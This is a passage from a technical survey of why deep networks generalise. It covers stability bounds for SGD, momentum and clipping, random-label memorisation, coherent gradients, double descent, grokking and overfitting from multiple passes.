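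However, label noise does not guarantee the floor. If all the weights of one ordinary layer are zero, the output and this loss are zero for every input, whatever the labels are. The lowest loss on the sphere is therefore a = 0 for any network built from several such layers. The proof still works if the training loss stays above some positive level, but only a measurement during the run can establish this. Normalised layers are also a problem because the gradient is at right angles to their weights. SGD therefore never shortens those weights, and the total length cannot shrink to zero as the proof requires, so the floor must fail at some point in a long run of such a network. Tracking only the length of the ordinary layers might fix this.

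Ma and colleagues also set the step size in an unusual way. They fix the effective step in advance and compute the actual step from the current length of the weights, which makes that step random. They prove that the bound holds for schedules whose average step is of order 1/√t or more, which is weaker than proving it for the fixed schedule 1/√t.

They also argue that their schedule trains faster than steps of order 1/t. For k = 3, steps of order 1/t shrink the weights more slowly, so the effective step is only of order 1/(t ln t). Over 500,000 steps, 1/t adds up to about 14 and 1/(t ln t) to about 3. Under further conditions, their theorem shows that the excess training loss is at most the initial excess divided by T^{cλ} for their schedule, and by (ln T)^{cλ} for steps of order 1/t. With cλ = 1 and T = 500,000, the divisors are 500,000 and 13. Both results are upper bounds, so comparing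 them doesn't prove that steps of order 1/t train more slowly.

The theorem's conditions also contradict each other for this loss. They require every example to satisfy the PL condition with a constant μ greater than 4k²M. At the direction where an example's loss is largest, with value M_i, the gradient points straight along the weights and has length kM_i. Reversing the sign of the last layer gives a direction where the loss is zero. The PL condition then implies that μ is at most k²M_i/2, which is at most an eighth of the theorem's lower bound. The paper's example, the loss (v₁² + 2v₂²)^{3/2}, has μ ≈ 19.7, but the theorem requires more than 100.

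The evidence for the speed advantage is therefore mainly experimental. In a test with a three-layer network, steps proportional to 1/(t‖w_t‖) reached about the same training accuracy as steps proportional to 1/√t, and both did better than steps proportional to 1/t. This is consistent with the idea that shrinking weights turn the first schedule into the second.

### Weight decay, clipping and dropout

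The earlier calculation for weight decay assumed that the loss could curve downwards as sharply as it curves upwards. If the downward curvature is at most κ on every example, a penalty of strength κ makes the loss convex, and the stability bound then grows only in proportion to the sum of the step sizes. A common strength of 0.0001 would be enough only if the loss were already almost convex. When the step sizes add up to 200, this strength reduces the amplification of differences by 2 per cent.

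Weight decay works differently in normalised layers, whose output does not change when the weights w are multiplied by a positive constant. The effective step size for the direction of the weights is therefore η/‖w‖². Weight decay shrinks ‖w‖, so the direction changes faster, and stability theory gives no reason to expect this to reduce the generalisation gap.

Clipping and dropout both reduce G, the bound on the gradient. In the nonconvex bound of Hardt and colleagues, G has the exponent 2/(βc + 1), so halving G halves the bound if βc = 1 but lowers it by only 12 per cent if βc = 10. These techniques therefore help least when βc is large, which is also when the bound is vacuous.

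Clipping can even undo the guarantee that small gradient steps on a smooth convex loss don't push two runs apart. Suppose the first run is one unit ahead of the second along the first coordinate, and their gradients are (1.1, 10) and (1, 0). A small ordinary step brings the runs closer together, because the first run has the larger slope along that coordinate and so moves back further. Clipping both gradients to length 1 turns them into about (0.11, 0.99) and (1, 0). The second run now moves back further, so the same step pushes the runs apart.

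*Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound on the gap between gradients to noise with infinite variance, for clipped SGD on nonconvex losses. A clipped step cannot be longer than the step size times the clipping threshold, which limits how far two runs can separate even when individual gradients are very large. If the variance is finite, the gradient of the population loss falls to order n^{−1/12} after about n^{1/3} steps, where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples that is 37 steps, so the result does not cover long training.

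### Momentum

Hardt and colleagues conjectured that momentum speeds up training but may worsen generalisation. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, show that for smooth convex losses the damage is limited. In the common form of momentum, each step moves the weights by η times

m_t = b·m_{t−1} + g_t,

where b is between 0 and 1. Their bound concerns the distance between two runs on datasets that differ in one example, averaged over datasets. Momentum increases this bound by a factor of at most 1/(1 − b)^{3/2}, which is about 32 for b = 0.9.

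Part of this factor only reflects longer steps. Each gradient keeps contributing to later steps, so in total it moves the weights by η/(1 − b) times its length, which is ten times as far as in plain SGD when b = 0.9. In very long runs, the bound grows only by that factor. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1 − b, SGD with momentum reaches the same excess population loss as plain SGD, of order 1/√n, up to constants. The proof also limits the step size to about 0.0025/β for b = 0.9.

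Momentum can be far less stable in other settings. The uniform stability of Nesterov's accelerated method, with exact gradients and momentum that approaches 1, can worsen exponentially with T even on a convex loss, according to a result of Attia and Koren cited by Lei and colleagues. This disproved a conjecture that the T²/n bound for quadratic losses holds for all convex losses. For stochastic gradients, Lei and colleagues prove that the average distance between the runs grows at most polynomially under any momentum schedule.

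None of these results covers nonconvex losses, where momentum also makes two runs separate faster. On the hill-shaped loss with η = 0.01, two runs reach opposite sides after 463 steps without momentum and after about 50 steps with momentum b = 0.9.

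## Why can uniform stability not explain why deep networks generalise?

A training procedure has the same uniform stability whatever data it trains on, but it can generalise well on one dataset and not at all on another. Uniform stability therefore cannot explain the difference. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this difference in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training the same networks on the same images with different labels.

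### Fitting random labels

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The group replaced every label with a random class and kept the new labels fixed throughout training. They trained each network by SGD with momentum, using the same step sizes as for the true labels and no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional image classifiers, used here in small versions. Batch normalisation layers normalise using averages over each batch.

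| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1.65 million | 100 | 82.00 | 100 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
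| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Every network memorised the random labels almost perfectly and did no better than guessing on the test images. The result also held on the much larger ImageNet dataset, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, where a full-sized Inception network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels and got 0.11 per cent of the test images right. With the true labels, the figures were 99.53 and 59.80 per cent. The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted images of pure Gaussian noise.

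Regularisation mostly failed to stop the networks memorising random labels. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18 per cent of the random labels. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the fully connected networks fitted random labels perfectly despite weight decay, but AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge. Good generalisation did not depend on regularisation either. Inception's test accuracy on the true labels was 89.05 per cent with random cropping and weight decay, and 85.75 per cent with neither.

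Networks of this size have more than enough weights to memorise their training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any chosen outputs on n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. The network projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide. Each of its n hidden units computes max{0, x − b_j}, with the threshold b_j just below the j-th point on the line. The first point then activates only the first unit, the second point activates the first two, and so on, so one can choose the output weights one at a time to give each input its chosen output. For the CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, this takes about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has.

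### From memorisation to instability

If SGD with these settings has uniform stability ε, measured by misclassification error, then its expected generalisation gap is at most ε for every data distribution, including one that labels images at random. With ten random classes, every classifier has a population error of at least 0.9. The training error was close to zero, so the gap was about 0.9, and ε must be at least about 0.9.

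Uniform stability is defined by the worst case over all datasets, so the same ε applies to the true labels, where Inception's generalisation gap was only 0.14. The best bound uniform stability could give is therefore more than six times that gap.

The argument also works for cross-entropy, the loss that the networks actually minimise. If labels are drawn uniformly at random from ten classes, the expected cross-entropy of any prediction is at least ln 10 ≈ 2.3, while the training loss can fall to almost zero, so the generalisation gap remains.

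By the same reasoning, if ε were 0.05, the expected training error on random labels could not be below 0.85. An algorithm with a small ε therefore cannot memorise random labels. SGD memorised almost all of them in these runs, so its ε cannot have been small.

The experiment also shows that some bounds that depend only on which functions a network can represent are uninformative. One such bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well these functions can match random signs. Since the networks fit random labels, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues expect this complexity to be close to its maximum of 1, which gives a trivial bound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this implies only that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, not that deep networks cannot generalise.

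### Why the stability theorem is not contradicted

These runs do not contradict the theorem of Hardt and colleagues for nonconvex losses, because it gives no useful bound for them. The theorem requires step sizes of at most c/t, but Inception's step size started at 0.1 and fell by only 5 per cent per epoch. With batches of 100, for example, it would still be 0.038 after 10,000 steps, so the schedule would satisfy the condition only if c were about 380 or more. The bound would then exceed 1 by the end of the second epoch, even with β = 1. The theorem also assumes a smooth loss and plain SGD, but the networks' activation max{0, x} has a kink and the runs used momentum.

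Zhang, Bengio and colleagues conclude that neural network training is not uniformly stable over many passes, and that further progress needs a weaker notion of stability. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, similarly interpret the experiment as showing that people in practice run SGD for so long that it stops being stable on some datasets.

The hill-shaped loss left open whether real networks have some additional property that makes SGD uniformly stable over several epochs. The random-label experiment rules this out for the networks and schedules it used. A sharper proof cannot help, because the uniform stability constant it would bound is large.

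### Do random labels take long enough to fit?

Stability might still help explain generalisation if SGD stops as soon as it has fitted the training data. It then stops earlier on true labels than on random ones, and the shorter run may be more stable. The argument above applies only to the longer run.

The difference in training time is too small for this to work. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues report that random labels increased training time only by a small constant factor, and the reading-group slides *understanding deep learning* give a factor of about three, based on the paper's plot of convergence times. In the learning curves, the loss hardly falls at first, then converges rapidly.

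Suppose that fitting the true labels takes T steps and fitting the random labels takes 3T. A stability bound that covers the random labels must be at least 0.9 after 3T steps. If the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, it is at least 0.3 after T steps, and if it grows as the square root, at least 0.52. Both are well above Inception's gap of 0.14 on the true labels. The nonconvex bound of Hardt and colleagues grows no faster than proportionally, so it is also at least 0.3 after T steps. A bound that grows exponentially could be small at T and large at 3T, but the exponential bounds for SGD are vacuous long before training ends.

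The link between training speed and generalisation holds up somewhat better as a rule of thumb. As the share of random labels grew, both the time to convergence and the final test error increased. But networks began to converge sooner on Gaussian noise images than on real images with random labels, although noise contains no information about the classes and the generalisation gap must be just as large. Fitting speed therefore depends on more than whether the data contain a pattern to learn.

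The result also means that proving SGD reaches zero training loss need not explain why a network generalises, because SGD does so whether or not the labels make sense.

### A threefold stretch at every step

The stability proof fails by a wide margin for real networks. Each shared step may stretch the distance between two runs by a factor of up to 1 + βη, which is at least about 3 at the edge of stability, where β is at least about 2/η.

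The distance may have grown by a factor of 10 billion after 21 steps, and by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁷ after the 329 steps that the VGG network of Cohen and colleagues needed. Smaller steps do not help much, because the sharpness tends to rise when the step size falls. SGD with small batches can stay well below the edge, but even with a β ten times smaller, the distance could grow by a factor of about 10⁷⁹ in a thousand steps.

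However, the measured sharpness is upward curvature, and only downward curvature of the same size would triple the distance. Smoothness limits upward and downward curvature equally, so a proof that uses only smoothness cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Stability on the actual data

Hardt and Recht (2021) accept in their textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, that results based on uniform stability "ultimately cannot explain the generalization performance of training large deep models". They argue that uniform stability does not depend on the data distribution, or even on the labels, whereas randomising the labels can make the generalisation gap as large as one likes.

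They still think a weaker, data-dependent notion of stability might work. As evidence, they trained two AlexNets on ImageNet datasets that differed in a single example and found that the distance between their weights grew sublinearly with the number of steps. Their theory cannot prove that it should. A small distance between the weights is a stronger property than a small difference in loss. But the plot covers only one architecture with real labels, so we can't tell from it whether the distance would be larger with random labels.

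The expected generalisation gap equals the on-average stability exactly, so the random-label argument cannot refute on-average stability. The equality also means that calling a network stable on average only restates that its expected gap is small. Explaining the small gap requires some other measurable property of the data and the training run that implies stability. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues observe that the weakest notions of stability have been difficult to use for this reason.

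Some stability bounds do vary with the labels. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) examines whether several families of bounds vary with the data, the architecture and the optimiser as the true error does. Uniform stability bounds do not vary with the data in this way. But a stability bound by Zhou and colleagues for several passes over the data rose with the share of corrupted labels on three datasets, and another, by Li and colleagues, was larger for randomly labelled CIFAR-10 than for the original. Kuzborskij and Lampert's data-dependent bound was very tight in their experiments, but it applies only to a single pass.

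*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), however, describes proofs that SGD is uniformly stable under extra conditions, such as the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, as an encouraging direction for understanding deep learning. Random labels restrict this approach too. With a cross-entropy gap of 2.3 on 50,000 randomly labelled examples and G = 1, the PL bound for accurately trained networks can hold only if the constant μ is at most about 0.00002. A μ large enough to give a useful bound could therefore hold for true labels but not for random ones, so assuming such a μ means assuming something about the data.

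### Coherent gradients

Chatterjee and Zielinski propose that stability depends on how similar the gradients of different examples are. Each step follows the average gradient. If many examples push a weight in the same direction, their gradients add up, and removing one of them changes little. If only one example pushes in some direction, removing it also removes the movement in that direction. Training therefore mostly follows the shared directions when the data has common patterns, but has to fit each example separately when the data is random.

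They illustrate this with a linear model that has six weights and four training examples. In the "real" dataset, each example has one feature of its own and one that all examples share, and the shared feature predicts the label. In the "random" dataset, the shared feature is always zero. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero. On the real data, the shared feature's weight grows four times as fast as the weight of each individual feature and ends at 0.8, while the four individual weights end at 0.2 in absolute value. On the random data, the four individual weights end at 1 in absolute value.

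Suppose one training example is replaced with a fresh one. On the real data, the prediction for the removed example falls from 1 to 0.8 in absolute value, and its squared loss, with the usual factor of ½, rises from 0 to 0.02. On the random data, the prediction falls to 0 and the loss rises to 0.5. Uniform stability is a worst case over all datasets, so for this algorithm it is at least 0.5 even when the training data are real, which is 25 times the change in loss on the real data.

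To measure this effect in networks, Chatterjee and Zielinski define the coherence α as the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared length of the individual gradients. It is 1 if all gradients are identical and 1/m if the m gradients are at right angles to each other, so mα estimates how many examples, including itself, each example helps. In the linear model, mα starts at 2.5 for the real data and 1 for the random data.

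They then trained the image classifier ResNet-50 by plain SGD on ImageNet and on a copy in which Gaussian noise replaced the images. Both runs reached near-perfect training accuracy. Measured on a sample of 50,000 examples, mα peaked at about 40 on the real images and stayed around 20 while the loss was falling. It usually stayed below 5 on the noise.

An intervention that replaced the average of three small-batch gradients with their median in each coordinate provides stronger evidence than this correlation. The median suppresses directions that only a few examples support. When noise replaced half the images, the gap between training and test accuracy was 77 percentage points with averaging and 26 with the median. The network trained with the median learned the real images and largely failed to learn the noisy ones. When all the images were noise, it learned nothing. On unmodified ImageNet,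 however, the median reduced the gap only from 47 to 43 points, so these weak directions explain memorised noise much better than the ordinary gap on real data.

The theory has other weaknesses, which Chatterjee and Zielinski partly acknowledge. When they repeated the experiment with AlexNet, mα reached 40 on the noise images as well, though its peak on real images was more than twice as high. They found that mα on the noise was close to 1 in the first layer, where the network apparently memorised the images, but high values in later layers hid this in the average. This explanation is plausible, but they looked for it after the overall measure had failed, and they have no rule for combining the layers into a prediction. They consider finding a better measure an important open problem.

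Their theorem does not help to predict the gap either. It bounds the expected gap by

(G²/n) Σ_t η_t √(2(1 − α_t)) Π_{k>t} (1 + βη_k),

where α_t is the coherence at step t. The product is the same worst-case amplification as before, up to a factor of three per step at the edge of stability. Even the peak value of mα = 40 for 50,000 examples gives α = 0.0008, which lowers the bound by only 0.04 per cent. With the same constants, the bounds for real images and for noise are therefore almost identical. Chatterjee and Zielinski call their bound extremely loose and useful only qualitatively.

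### Assumptions from outside the data

More recent papers differ on what should replace uniform stability. The title of *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 reissue of the random-label paper, implies that the question was still open five years later. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) keeps stability as one possible route from optimisation to generalisation, but considers the whole training set-up. The same architecture may keep or lose traces of its starting weights, depending on the number of updates, batch size, step size and regularisation.

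Starting weights matter especially when the labels are random. According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that memorise the same random labels make substantially different predictions on unseen inputs.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that all learning requires an inductive bias, an assumption about which functions are more likely. Suppose a function maps the integers from 0 to 18 to the same range, and its values at 4, 8 and 11 are 4, 8 and 11. Of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit these observations, exactly 19¹⁵ give each possible value at 0, so the observations alone don't favour any value. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, gives 0, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), calculated modulo 19, fits just as well and gives 9. Preferring the first function requires an inductive bias. Past experience cannot supply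 all of this bias, because generalising from earlier problems to new ones needs such an assumption too.

A guarantee that holds for every dataset cannot be useful. A learner restricted to few functions has a small generalisation gap, but it may fit the training data badly, as a uniformly stable algorithm must on random labels. A learner that can fit anything has a small gap only if its bias suits the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing theories of why networks do not overfit apply to practical networks, and they cite results on both sides.

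Their candidate for the missing bias is Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of all computer programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. They let the programs use all information already available, and prove that another predictor can do better only to the extent that it already contains information about the data. No computer can run this method exactly, and the evidence that current AI systems approximate it is preliminary. The theorem concerns prediction with unlimited computation, so it does not bound the generalisation gap of a particular network after T steps of SGD.

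## Does longer training widen the gap in practice?

In most experiments, the generalisation gap widens as training continues, and larger steps widen it faster. The test loss often keeps falling at the same time, and in some settings the gap narrows again late in training. Stability bounds are upper limits on the gap, so none of this contradicts them. But Hardt and colleagues also drew practical advice from their theory, which experiments can test directly. They advised engineers to prefer the networks that reach a low training error fastest, because those should generalise best.

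### Twin networks

Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one randomly chosen example. Every 100 steps they measured the distance between the two networks' weights, layer by layer, and once per epoch they recorded the training and test errors.

| Data | Network | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer | Batches of 60 |
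| CIFAR-10 | Three convolutional layers | Constant step sizes, no regularisation or data augmentation |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | Dropout, regularisation and data augmentation |
| Penn Treebank, 929,000 words of English | LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, with two layers of 200 units | Batches of 20, no dropout |

Halving the step size typically halved the gap, in both accuracy and cross-entropy. The pattern was clearest on CIFAR-10, in runs of 20 and 60 epochs. The convex stability bound 2G²ηT/n is also proportional to η, although the loss of these networks is not convex. However, a network trained with smaller steps for the same number of epochs also fits its training data less closely. The gap may be smaller only for that reason, so the result does not imply a lower test error.

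The distance between the twin networks grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth. It also closely tracked the gap, but that alone is weak evidence because both quantities start near zero and grow during training. Two interventions are more convincing. On MNIST, replacing cross-entropy with squared loss reduced both the distance and the gap. On ImageNet, the networks moved apart considerably faster when the differing example came at the beginning of each epoch than at the end. This supports the step in the nonconvex proof that relies on SGD reaching the differing example late.

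### Does fast training predict a small gap?

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three values for each of seven settings. They stopped each network when its training cross-entropy reached 0.01, so that they could compare networks that had fitted their data equally well. If every network had trained for the same number of epochs, those that learned faster would have fitted the data more closely, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the gap.

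They then counted the steps each network took to reach a training loss of 0.1. They compared this count with the gap using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the average score over all pairs of networks. A pair scores +1 if the network that took more steps has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller one. If the advice to prefer fast training were right, the correlation would be positive. It was −0.264, so in about 63 per cent of pairs the slower network had the smaller gap. For the steps between a loss of 0.1 and 0.01, the correlation was −0.088, which is close to zero.

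The overall figure hides large differences between the settings. The table shows the correlation among networks that differed in only one of them.

| Setting that differs | Correlation between steps to a loss of 0.1 and the gap |
|---|---|
| Dropout | −0.861 |
| Batch size | −0.664 |
| Weight decay | −0.628 |
| Step size | −0.255 |
| Optimiser | −0.030 |
| Width | 0.043 |
| Depth | 0.440 |

Dropout and weight decay both slow fitting and discourage memorisation, so they produce a negative correlation between training time and the generalisation gap even if slower training does not itself reduce the gap. Part of the batch-size effect comes from counting steps instead of epochs, since an epoch with batches of 32 has four times as many steps as one with batches of 128. Depth is the only setting for which fast training clearly went with a small gap.

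Jiang and colleagues also measured how much information the step count gives about the gap once one knows up to two of the settings. It scored 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, so training speed adds very little information beyond what the settings provide. The best measure they tested scored 0.054. It is based on how far one can perturb the weights, in proportion to their size, before the training error rises.

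The effect of the step size also depends on the stopping rule. At equal training loss, a larger step size went with a smaller gap in roughly 87 per cent of comparisons, whereas Hardt and colleagues found a larger gap after the same number of epochs. Both results can hold for the same network, because large steps fit the data sooner, which widens the gap at a given epoch, but lead to weights that generalise better at the same training loss.

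Later work gives reason to be careful with all such correlations. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues and found, for each one, at least one experimental setting in which the measure always predicted the wrong direction of change. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are fragile.

### More updates for large batches

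Large batches allow engineers to spread training over many processors, but they often lower the test accuracy. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, attributed this loss to the number of updates. With the same number of epochs, batches of 4,096 give 32 times fewer updates than batches of 128. They first made the step size √32 ≈ 5.7 times larger and computed the averages for batch normalisation over small groups of 128 examples. They then also trained for 32 times as many epochs, so that the number of updates was the same as with small batches. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent. (The small batch was 256 for the wide ResNet.)

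| Network and data | Small batch | Batch of 4,096 | With larger steps and adjusted normalisation | With as many updates as the small batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27 | 97.05 | 97.60 | 98.53 |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83 | 86.10 | 90.50 | 93.07 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 84.1 | 91.50 | 93.03 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 61.25 | 51.50 | 57.5 | 63.20 |
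| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70 | 68.15 | 71.20 | 73.57 |

More updates recovered all or nearly all of the lost accuracy, although the network now used each example 32 times as often. Hoffer and colleagues use "generalization gap" to mean this lost accuracy rather than the difference between population and training loss. The two move together, however, if every network fitted its training images almost perfectly. In that case, the gap between training and test accuracy for ResNet-44 would be about 14 percentage points with the ordinary large batch and 7 after the extra training.

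Stability theory does not predict this. In a batch of B examples, the differing example appears B times as often but has only 1/B of the influence on each step, so each step still pushes two runs apart by at most 2ηG/n on average. The convex bound therefore depends only on the sum of the step sizes. It is 32 times smaller for the ordinary large-batch run than for the small-batch run, and 5.7 times larger for the long large-batch run. Yet the ordinary large-batch run had the worst accuracy in every row, and the long one matched or beat the small-batch run in all but one. The convex bound is only a rough guide for these nonconvex losses, but the nonconvex bounds also grow with the number and size of the steps.

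Hoffer and colleagues explain the benefit by how far the weights travel from their starting point. They found that this distance grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, for all batch sizes. They suggest, in what they call an informal argument, that wide minima, which they assume generalise better, take many updates to reach. They also found that continuing with a high step size after the validation error had levelled off improved the final accuracy, because the error dropped sharply when they then lowered the step size.

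The mechanism is clearer in logistic regression. Soudry and colleagues proved that when a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent makes the weights grow in proportion to log t, where t is the number of steps, and their direction approaches the one with the largest margin. The margin keeps improving slowly after the training error is very low, so further steps can improve predictions on new data without visibly changing training accuracy.

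### Epoch-wise double descent

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs with the optimiser Adam. They had replaced a fraction of the training labels with random wrong ones, which stayed fixed throughout. With 20 per cent of the labels wrong, the test error followed one of three courses:

- In networks too small to fit the training set, it fell throughout.
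- In medium-sized networks that could only just fit it, it fell and then rose, so early stopping was best.
- In large networks, it fell, rose until the network had almost fitted the training set, and then fell again.

They call the third course epoch-wise double descent. It also appeared on CIFAR-100 and in a five-layer network trained by SGD with step sizes proportional to 1/√t.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this using effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no training error. It increases with network size and training time. They conjecture that the test error peaks when this number is close to n. At that point, the procedure can barely fit the data, so fitting even a few wrong labels distorts the whole function. Beyond it, many functions fit the data, and SGD can find one that fits the wrong labels while still predicting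 well elsewhere. The hypothesis is informal because they have no principled way to choose the threshold for "almost no training error" or to say how wide the critical region around n is.

With label noise, longer training can also widen the gap while lowering the test error. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of the labels are wrong in both the training data and fresh data. A network that has memorised every training label has zero training error but is wrong on at least 10 per cent of fresh labels, so its gap is at least 10 points even if it recognises every image correctly. A network that stops earlier may misclassify 15 per cent of fresh images and have a training error close to its test error of 23 per cent. If it trains until it has memorised the training labels and then misclassifies only 12 per cent of fresh images, its test error falls to about 21 per cent, while the gap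 grows from almost zero to 21 points. In the experiment with 10 per cent label noise, the test error at the end of training could indeed be lower than at its first minimum.

*Forget Me Not* (2025) looked at what networks learn during the second descent. Most of the training examples they memorise in this phase have correct labels, and the test images they now get right often differ from those they got wrong during the earlier rise in error. The paper concludes that networks learn useful but difficult patterns at the same time as irrelevant features of the mislabelled examples. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reproduced double descent over 4,000 epochs with an almost identical set-up, again corrupting labels to induce it.

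Outside such set-ups, the second descent does not always appear. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise four kinds of particle collision. The test loss showed a double descent on 7 million events in their natural, unequal proportions, but none on 800,000 events in equal proportions. The datasets also differ in size, so class imbalance is only one possible cause of the difference. In *From Gradient-Boosted Trees to Deep Recommenders* (2026), a network with 37 million parameters trained on noisy customer-support data for 200 epochs. Its validation score peaked at 0.74 in epoch 16, then declined steadily to 0.29 without recovering.

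*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) found the same three regimes in image generators. In the largest models, the test loss fell until about 10,000 updates, rose, then fell again. The second descent did not last, because every sufficiently expressive model eventually returned to memorising its training images. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, possibly because practices such as early stopping prevent it. Language models that repeat their training text usually show the ordinary U-shaped loss curve.

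### Grokking

The longest delay between fitting and generalising occurs on small arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on equations of the form x/y = c, modulo 97. Each number was represented by an abstract symbol that gave the network no information about its size or order. Half of the roughly 9,300 possible equations formed the training set.

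The network fitted its training equations almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalisation before step 100,000, and its accuracy on the held-out half of the equations came close to perfect only after nearly a million steps, which is over 100,000 epochs with batches of 512. The validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell. The gap between training and validation accuracy grew from zero to almost 100 percentage points, then closed again while training accuracy hardly changed.

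Power and colleagues call this delayed generalisation grokking. It typically occurred when the training set was only just large enough for the network to generalise. Training and validation accuracy rose more nearly together with more data, and the delay grew very quickly as the data shrank. On a task that involved composing permutations, when the network trained on around 25 to 30 per cent of the data, cutting that share by one percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, cutting it by five points would multiply the time by between five and eight. On some tasks, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even when it trained on 95 per cent of the equations.

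In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay to the size of the weights. When they plotted loss against the norm of the weights, the training loss was L-shaped, high for small norms and low for all larger ones. The test loss was U-shaped, low only for intermediate norms. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly but generalise only later, once its weights have shrunk enough. Using this explanation, they induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

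*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) supports the explanation. Weight decay was the main factor in whether and when networks grokked, and generalisation began at a consistent weight norm. But weight decay cannot fully explain grokking, because the million-step run of Power and colleagues used none.

Other work from 2026 finds that grokking occurs only in a narrow range of conditions. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. The range of model sizes that grokked consistently narrowed as the modulus grew, and for the moduli 193, 197 and 199, no size showed delayed generalisation in all ten random seeds. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied a transformer with about 12,000 parameters. Single runs had suggested three clear findings, including that the number of processor threads determined whether the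 network grokked, but repeated runs with different seeds refuted all three.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found a milder version of the delay in language models with 35 to 130 million parameters. On grammar tests, training accuracy generally became high before validation accuracy did. The smallest model reached 80 per cent validation accuracy sooner than the largest on most datasets.

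### The worst case: one extra pass

Extra training can also do far more harm than in any of these experiments. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, study losses that are convex and Lipschitz but may have kinks, with the weights confined to a ball. On such losses, one pass of SGD with a step size of order 1/√n brings the population loss within order 1/√n of its minimum, which is the best possible rate. They construct a loss on which a second pass with the same step size raises the population loss above the minimum by a constant that does not shrink however large n is. From the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess is of order

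1/(ηT) + η√T.

Unlike this result, the convex bound of Hardt and colleagues assumes a smooth loss, so it does not cover losses with kinks. With η = 1/√n, G = 1 and n = 50,000, their bound on uniform stability is only 0.018 after two passes.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out what happens instead. Let u and v be the weights of two runs, and d the difference between their gradients on the same example. A shared step changes their squared distance to

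‖u − v‖² − 2η⟨d, u − v⟩ + η²‖d‖².

On a smooth convex loss with η ≤ 2/β, the middle term is always large enough to cancel the last one. Without smoothness, convexity guarantees only that the middle term does not increase the distance. The gradients can differ by up to 2G, so every shared step can add up to 4η²G² to the squared distance. After T steps the runs can be up to 2ηG√T apart, plus the separation caused directly by the differing example. This effect appeared in a single step when the two runs jumped past each other on the loss |w|.

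Bassily and colleagues prove matching lower bounds, so the extra term of order η√T is unavoidable when there are many parameters. With η = 1/√n, the stability bound is already vacuous after one pass over the data.

The runs can therefore be unstable in the first pass, but the population loss worsens only from the second pass onward. During the first pass, every example is new to the network, so each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss. This guarantees a low population loss without requiring a bound on the gap. Vansover-Hager and colleagues construct a loss on which one pass nearly minimises the population loss but leaves the training loss above its minimum by a constant, so the gap is large and negative.

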